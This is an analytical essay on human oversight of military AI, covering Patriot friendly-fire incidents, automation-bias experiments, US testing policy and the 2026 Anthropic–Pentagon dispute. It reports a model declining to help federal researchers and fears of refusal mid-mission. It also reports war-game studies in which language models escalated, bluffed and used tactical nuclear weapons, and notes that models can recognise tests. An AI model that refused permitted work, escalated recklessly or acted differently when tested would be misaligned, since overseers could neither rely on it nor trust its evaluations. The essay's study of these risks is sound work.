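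Formal approval is therefore a poor measure of control. To control a weapon effectively, a person needs time to check its choice, information that could reveal a mistake, and the authority to refuse. If the software is wrong about a share p of its targets, and supervisors catch a share c of those errors, the error rate after their review is

p × (1 − c)

If software is wrong 5 per cent of the time and supervisors catch four in five of its errors, the rate of uncaught errors is 1 per cent. If supervisors are so rushed that they catch only one in five, the rate is still 4 per cent, even though a person has approved every attack.

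### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of its flight path and its failure to answer an electronic challenge called IFF (identification friend or foe). The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria were too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. Its IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the crew could not see.

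Patriot crews see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review described. This crew saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They challenged the aircraft, got no answer and fired, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen.

The crew had some time and were free to hold their fire, but they had almost no information that could have shown the computer was wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air traffic. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. US Central Command's investigators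 found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

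Central Command gave a slightly different account. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, and another made the same mistake seconds later. Their agreement must have looked like confirmation, but two batteries of the same design can easily be wrong for the same reason. In Hawley's account, the extra human step failed because the officer did not understand what his order would do.

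The supervisors' task was harder than the overall record suggests. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of war, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriots engaged only 11 targets, two of which were friendly. Operators could watch thousands of aircraft pass safely and come to trust a system that was wrong in 18 per cent of its engagements.

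The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to stay alert for long periods when nothing happens. People also lose skills they don't use. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had become worse at tracking everything else in the sky.

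The Army changed its training afterwards, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. The problem extends beyond Patriots. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

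The Patriot's software followed rules that people had written, so these cases are evidence about supervision but not about machine learning. Supervising a learning system may be even harder, because nobody can list its criteria for the crew. But investigators study shootdowns much more closely than near misses, so nobody knows how many mistakes Patriot operators have caught.

More human control can also leave troops dangerously exposed. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required that it approve every Patriot launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively ended Patriot's use in the war, and the troops it protected were lucky that no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system.

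### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments in which the researchers know the right answer can show how often people follow bad advice from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. They tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little were most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

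If the same is true of soldiers, a short course on AI could make them trust it too much. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because it compared people who already knew different amounts about AI rather than training them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and finds large differences in knowledge of AI. However, in a statistical model that adjusts for other characteristics, AI background has almost no relationship with automation bias (a coefficient of 0.009, with a standard error of 0.015). This doesn't contradict Horowitz and Kahn, because a linear model can miss a relationship that rises and then levels off. But it gives little support to the hope that armed forces can correct automation bias by teaching people about AI.

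Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task closer to targeting. In two experiments with 558 people in total, participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

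Those people were not necessarily being foolish. Suppose that a participant is right 70 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the robot is more likely to be correct:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

Changing the answer is then sensible, and the mistake is in the belief about the robot. So whether supervisors can catch failures depends partly on whether the system's reliability is understood. A soldier who has never seen a trustworthy error rate for her software has no good way of knowing when to overrule it. She may also trust it too little and reject correct warnings, as a missile crew might during a real attack.

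None of the participants were answering to a commander, risking their careers or facing an enemy missile. Real danger could make people more careful, but it also leaves them less time, and a real targeting program would be right more often than chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence that automation bias exists, but they can't establish the value of c for a particular headquarters.

### When the software only advises

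In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support software shapes a person's choice of what to attack before the person makes it. They therefore dispute that such software is much safer than an autonomous weapon just because a person decides. They note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support software.

In one example, analysts ask a system for targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. When one target is about to move, the system offers a new plan using a weapon with a larger blast. A targeting officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the options.

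Those three people can reject any target on the list, but they cannot see a better one that the software left out. If they doubt a target, they may turn to the estimate of civilian harm, but it comes from the same system and perhaps the same outdated map. They could check much more effectively with a new picture of the building or an analyst who had not seen the software's answer.

Faster software can also increase the number of errors even if it is no less accurate. Suppose a headquarters approves 100 targets a day and 1 per cent of them are wrong after review. It buys software that lets it approve 500 a day, but its reviewers now have less time for each target, and 4 per cent of those approved are wrong. Wrong approvals rise from one a day to 20.

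Commanders could prevent many failures of human review by assigning more reviewers. At the wartime pace in Iran of about 340 targets a day, checking each target independently for half an hour would take 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for the US armed forces, though analysts with the right training may be scarce. If reviewers get only 20 seconds for each name, as an Israeli officer said of Lavender, commanders have probably chosen that limit.

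Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, suggests that armed forces could save reviewers' time by acting immediately on the software's high-confidence identifications, having people review those with medium confidence, and collecting more information on the rest. But confident mistakes, like the panda classified as a gibbon, would go through unchecked. Her rule is safe only if testers have shown that high confidence means high accuracy under the conditions of the war in which the software is used.

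Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry that officers who routinely defer to software will lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves, much as Patriot officers lost some of their skills. Supervisors still have a better chance of catching errors in decision support than in missile defence. An analyst who has hours, a separate source of information and a commander open to objections can catch many errors. The premise that supervisors can't reliably catch failures is much stronger for people who have only seconds and one screen.

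### A legal minimum of five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The figure rests largely on a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. The group reads the research as showing that people can grasp very little in under three seconds, and that extra time helps until about seven. Deciding whether a radar symbol is a missile or an airliner could easily take longer than noticing a lorry in the next lane.

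The proposed five-second minimum would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down lacked information rather than time. The group says the crew had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. A rule requiring explicit approval might have saved the F/A-18, because the officer never meant to fire, but the exemption seems designed for uses such as missile defence.

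A five-second delay per target would barely slow a planned campaign. If it had applied to all 13,000 targets struck in Iran, the waiting would have totaled about 18 hours. It would also have achieved very little, since nobody can check whether a building is a school in five seconds.

The rule would matter most for drones that lose their radio link. Nobody can use a decision window without a link, so a commander who wanted such a drone to pick its own targets would need a waiver. The group accepts that jamming is the strongest military case for autonomy, but it wants to make commanders justify removing people from the decision. That requirement is useful, but it comes from the waiver process and would work equally well with a longer or shorter window. It would achieve much less if commanders issued waivers routinely in a war with heavy jamming. The group says that time to decide is necessary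 but not sufficient.

### When fast systems react to each other

Supervisors may also miss a danger that does not come from a fault in their own system. Suppose that state A's software answers each hostile act with one 1.5 times as strong, while state B's software answers with one only 0.8 times as strong. B's software looks restrained, yet each full exchange multiplies the violence by

1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2

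After 25 exchanges, the attacks are about 95 times as strong as at the start. Leaders have more than three weeks to stop the escalation if each exchange takes a day, but less than half a minute if each takes a second. Had B's software answered with 0.6 times the strength, the product would have been 0.9 and the clash would have died down. A cannot find out whether a clash will escalate by testing its own software, because the result also depends on B's software, which B keeps secret.

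Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour in the "flash crash". The US regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, 2010), describes how an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that rose with trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the original program sell faster.

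In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points that day before recovering much of the loss. Each program broadly followed its instructions, and nobody intended a crash.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. A short pause can therefore work when it applies to everybody at once, and the exchange had the power to impose one. Officials also later cancelled the most absurd trades. Two armies have no shared authority that can stop them both, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

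Comparing military AI to automated trading overstates the danger in one respect. Trading programs can react in thousandths of a second, but ships take days to cross an ocean and even a ballistic missile takes minutes to arrive. Those delays give people time that traders do not have. The comparison fits cyber operations best, because malicious software can spread without anything physically moving. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes NotPetya, a Russian cyberweapon that spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, also spread around the world, but its designers built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage.

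### Language models in war games

Software might also escalate a conflict through the choices it makes or recommends. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had copies of a language model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. They tried five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict, and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations.

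All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, was the most violent. It would be a poor choice of adviser, but its behaviour suggests that this later training affects how a model handles a crisis.

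Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a closer test of nuclear decisions with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, so it could bluff. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing.

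GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached. In 86 per cent of the games, accidents took an action further than the model had chosen, so the models' decisions were not the only cause of the violence.

Twenty out of 21 games is too many to be chance, but the result applies only to those models in that game. Payne decided which actions were available and how a country could win. A model trained on decades of nuclear strategy and thrillers may also have treated the task as a story that called for using nuclear weapons. Some models can recognise a test, and nothing in these games gave them a reason to act as though the consequences were real. The developers have since replaced all three models.

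The games also did not directly compare the models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) did so for a different crisis, a fictional confrontation between the United States and China, using 214 national-security experts and teams of players simulated by language models. The models' overall choices often resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices.

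In a real command system, a president has advisers, allies and officers who may refuse an order, and no government is known to let a chatbot decide on war. The games therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that AI will start a war. They are more relevant to AI's use as an adviser. If a model tends to favour force when time is short, and rushed officers tend to accept its recommendations, its bias could influence a decision that people formally make.

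### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning and can't take back a launch. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had fired five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this to be a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars did not confirm the launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm.

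Petrov succeeded where the Patriot crew failed partly because he had another source of information and a reason to doubt the computer. His single success is weak evidence that another officer would do as well.

Better software might prevent such false alarms, but testers could not show that it was good enough by running it and counting its errors. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any day is one in a million. If a program never misses an attack and gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days, only about one in 1,000 of its alarms would be real. For half its alarms to be real, it could give only one false alarm in a million days, or about 2,700 years. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 8,200 years without a false alarm to confirm that rate. Simulations would be faster, but they could include only attacks and accidents that somebody had imagined.

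States have nonetheless had reasons to automate. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. They suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a system could arguably improve safety, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch at the first warning. Accounts differ on how automatic the Soviet system was, and some say a small crew would have made the final decision.

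Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, as the United States and China did jointly in 2024. But human control does not ensure that the information behind a decision is right. A president could personally order a launch because an AI system had misread a radar signal or recommended a response.

### Whether AI could make escalation less likely

People have made terrible mistakes in crises without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Kreps notes that investigators found the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed, but operators under stress had misread ambiguous signals. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew thought it was descending to attack. Software that flagged the contradiction might have saved everyone on board.

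Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might be less prone to the emotions and misperceptions that distort human decisions. But it can make worse decisions under pressure, as GPT-5.2 did when it faced a deadline. It may also miss what people grasp intuitively, such as an enemy's need to back down without humiliation.

The argument about information is more convincing. The Defense Science Board found that American air-defence systems in 2003 were poor at sharing what they detected, and the British inquiry thought that a wider view would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado. Software that combined radar tracks with flight plans could have supplied that view. This would make human supervision more effective, provided the software's information was independent of the system it was checking and no enemy had corrupted it.

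Uncrewed weapons may also make it easier for leaders to show restraint. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike back but called off the attack, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if Iran had killed an American pilot.

But states may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and their rivals may be quicker to shoot at drones. Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of leading to retaliation, and losing a drone only a 2 per cent chance. If a state loses ten drones where it would otherwise have lost one crewed aircraft, and each decision to retaliate is independent, the chance of at least one retaliation rises from 10 to about 18 per cent.

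## Rules and testing inside states

Supervisors will miss some failures, so a state has good reason to look for them before it fields a system. It can require tests, restrict what its forces may do with AI, or let suppliers write limits into their contracts, all without its rivals' consent. But programme offices often cut testing because their superiors judge them by deadlines and usage, while other people suffer the harm when a system fails. A rule that only adds a form won't change those incentives. It must also penalise fielding an untested system or give officials information that makes them want to wait.

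### What a test process has to include

Suppose a navy wants software for uncrewed boats that can tell warships from fishing vessels. Somebody first has to write down the error rate the navy will accept and the conditions of use, such as the seas, weather and distances. A commander who later takes the boats into Arctic ice can at least see from that list that they haven't been tested there.

The people who run the tests should not gain from a pass. Suppose the navy asks for 60 trials without an error. Software that is wrong once in 20 times has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if the developer can run the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 38 per cent. Independent testers therefore need every result, including those from abandoned runs. They also have to keep their test pictures secret, or the developer can train the software on them.

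Updates are harder to test, because testers can't repeat months of work for every new version. One compromise is to run a fixed set of checks for the most dangerous errors after any change, and the full tests only after a large one. The boats keep the old version until the new one passes. The supplier can't sell the improvement until the testers finish, so it has a reason to help them.

Monitoring can catch problems that the tests missed. Suppose the software had a 1 per cent error rate in testing, and analysts check 200 of its answers each week, chosen at random. At that rate, they should expect two errors a week. If they raise the alarm at seven or more, they will raise a false alarm less than once in four years on average. If the true error rate rises to 5 per cent because the enemy has changed its ships, they have an 88 per cent chance of noticing in the first week. This works only if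 the analysts can find out what each vessel really was.

Finally, an official needs the authority to withdraw the software without asking the office that bought it. That official also needs a fallback, such as an older version or a human crew, because few people would switch off a flawed system during a war if they had nothing to replace it with.

Testing most changes the incentive to race when officials have underestimated the danger, because accurate results then give them a reason to wait regardless of what a rival does. If the danger is small enough that a state still benefits from racing, as it can in the two-state game described earlier, accurate tests will only confirm that benefit.

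### The Pentagon's test office

The United States already has independent testers for major weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and the director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapons programme can't go into full production until the director has reported on its operational tests, and the contractor's employees may not help run those tests.

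The law requires a report on the tests but does not require the weapon to pass them. The Pentagon can still buy a weapon that did badly, but Congress will know and can refuse the money. That is a real incentive to do well, but it is weaker for AI because Congress wrote the law with large programmes in mind, and a software tool bought under a small contract may never reach the director.

In a memorandum of May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senate appropriators have proposed $1.07 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, of which $300 million is about 0.03 per cent.

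He had a point about duplication, since the armed services run most of the tests and the director's staff mainly approve the plans and judge the results. But the services' testers work for the same chiefs who want the weapons, while the director's staff have the least to gain from a pass. The director now has fewer staff to examine systems that are harder to test than a rifle or a helicopter.

### What reviewers have found

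RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces, reviewed the Pentagon's AI efforts in 2019. It concluded that methods for testing and verifying AI were nowhere close to ensuring that applications would be safe and perform well, especially in safety-critical systems.

GAO's reviews since then have mostly been about management. GAO found that the department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the risks of adopting the technology, and that its inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. In another review, GAO asked for a timeline for defining who belongs to the department's AI workforce, but as of September 2025 the department had sent no update. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), GAO told federal agencies, including the Pentagon, to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases, which could help them avoid buying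 systems with the same faults again.

The most relevant review, which GAO published on 14 October 2026, examined "Responsible AI", the US Defense Department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The deputy secretary set out six tenets for it in a 2021 memorandum, and officials later turned these into 64 planned pieces of work. By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI.

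The auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in building one AI project. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a report on the review by the Russian newspaper site aif.ru, lists some of the projects, including drone-spotting sensors for the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle, target recognition for uncrewed boats, and AI agents that would help Marine battalions make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters.

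The survey results appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story by NPR:

| Answer about the official's own project | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

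Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Identifying risks is also a good sign, because a team that found none would probably not have looked hard.

Ten projects are too small a sample to support firm conclusions about all 378. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three answers out of ten would be consistent with a share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. "Don't know" may mean only that someone else is planning the monitoring, and a project can depart from the tenets and still be tested thoroughly. The survey shows that some teams building military AI do not closely follow the department's own guidance, but not that they have fielded anything too early.

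GAO's findings about the responsible office are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished in April 2026. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts. A council where the department's branches were supposed to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials from four branches ran into difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

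The division has three people, or one for every 126 uses of AI. Even a full staff of ten could hardly examine 38 projects each, so most of the checking has to happen within the projects. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had moved the whole AI office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also leads the push to adopt the technology. The AI chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary.

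Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were in "a memo" and not a department instruction. Teams apparently face no penalty for ignoring them. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. The changes would help teams that want advice, but neither the council nor the division would gain the power to stop a team from skipping a test.

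Owen Daniels of CSET argues that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". If he is right, commanders have their own reason to want the tests, at least where a failure would hurt their troops.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has more force than the tenets. It allows autonomous weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean deciding where and when to launch a weapon without approving each target. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon's behaviour later changes, for example through machine learning, they must test it again.

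In the United States, senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The reviews give a programme office a reason to test early, since it may otherwise spend years on a weapon it can't field. They also mean that particular people will have to explain their approval if something goes wrong.

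Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt from the review, and this exemption covers the Patriot's job. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is only department policy, though by Steckler's account it was still in force in August 2026.

The directive's largest gap is that it does not cover decision-support software. Senior officials must review a drone that uses a classifier to find missile launchers and attacks them without human approval. The directive does not require this review if a company puts the same classifier in a program that shows targets to an officer, who approves one every 20 seconds. A supplier in a hurry therefore has a reason to keep a nominal human decision in the design, even if the person approving targets catches almost no errors.

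Britain's rules are broader. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, sets requirements for AI throughout the ministry's work and for the whole life of a system. It covers software that only gives advice, which removes the incentive to relabel a weapon as an advisory tool. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its AI. But the directive is ministry policy, not statute, and GAO's findings show that a project team might not follow guidance it has read.

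### What Congress has required

Congress could close the gap by law, but so far it has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. It also requires a team from across the department to write, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing AI models.

The notification changes the incentive slightly, because an official who grants a waiver may have to defend it at a hearing. The framework could have a larger effect if the department bought only models that passed the framework's assessments. But the framework is due about 17 months after Hegseth told officials to make new models available within 30 days of release, so the department may choose and install many models before it has an agreed way to judge them.

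Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill by late November 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A Senate panel backed rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the title of Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) indicates. Negotiators were still working on a joint text when the House committee's chairman spoke about it in Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending. They could still drop the AI rules that the Senate panel approved.

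Stricter rules may soon have more political support. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the committees on 3 January 2027, with Senator Jack Reed in line to lead the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In September, Reed and two colleagues wrote to the administration that agencies seemed to have put adopting AI faster ahead of governing it. If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends, the next one will have to start again.

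A law would be most useful if it controlled funding. Congress could, for example, refuse to fund a targeting program beyond a trial until independent testers had reported its error rate. Skipping the tests would then delay the program.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, argued over limits on military AI. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks when the Pentagon asked in January for the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

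In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a customer not to rely on the company's models to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence, but said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the local radio station WFMD reported. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do now than about who should decide. Parnell's assurance was weaker than a contract, because the department can change its position and its own directive allows such autonomous weapons.

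The best argument for the government is that the military can't depend on a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) makes it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer who has planned a raid around a tool can't stop to ask a company's lawyers whether the raid fits its terms of service.

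President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation went further than ending a contract because it also restricted what defence contractors could use. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, DC.

In California, a judge suspended the measures in March (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*), and Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unlawful and that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI.

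The appeals court in Washington interpreted a different law and reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown the judges that the model once declined to help researchers at a federal agency, and that the company had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The majority thought this fear was reasonable and held that the law did not require malice by Anthropic, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

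Judges also raised reliability at the hearing in May. Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But any neural network is a black box in this sense, including the models that have replaced Claude.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis critical of the ruling, reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after installing it. The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of every supplier of a frontier model. If unpredictability and updates are grounds for exclusion, the department has reason to test all its suppliers' models for them, not only those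 from Anthropic, whose contract it disliked.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but this one may have a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with the Californian ruling. Morse thinks the court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion upheld in Washington remains in force in the meantime.

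The break between the company and the government is only partial. By 1 December Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some organisations in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Nobody has published how serious these flaws were or how many were fixed, so the count is little help in judging how much security the Pentagon may be giving up.

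### Whether a supplier's contract is a proper safeguard

A supplier often knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and a contract can take effect years before a law. But the customer can switch suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, including all of Maven's. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

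If each of the eight companies with agreements for the classified networks independently had an even chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that all eight would refuse would be less than 1 in 200. However, the companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. After what happened to Anthropic, they have a strong reason to agree to what the department wants. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates it lost billions of dollars in business.

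Seventeen former national-security officials raised this danger when they urged the court to reconsider. They argued that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A supplier that doubts its model's reliability might then keep quiet, and the department may have too few testers to find the problem itself.

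OpenAI's contracts are evidence that some limits can survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company says they rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions". On paper this list is longer than Anthropic's. But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael describing Anthropic's terms more broadly on CNBC in November, saying that they also barred battlefield management and weapons development. That may help explain why the department accepted one company's limits and not the other's. The exact wording also matters, because if a clause forbids only what law or department policy already forbids, the department can loosen it by rewriting the policy.

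Contract limits also miss much of the danger. Claude helped Maven's operators process targets, but people approved the strikes, so this use was neither domestic surveillance nor a fully autonomous weapon. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, no one would have had to measure how often Maven was wrong. On a classified network, the supplier may also be unable to see whether the customer is keeping to the terms.

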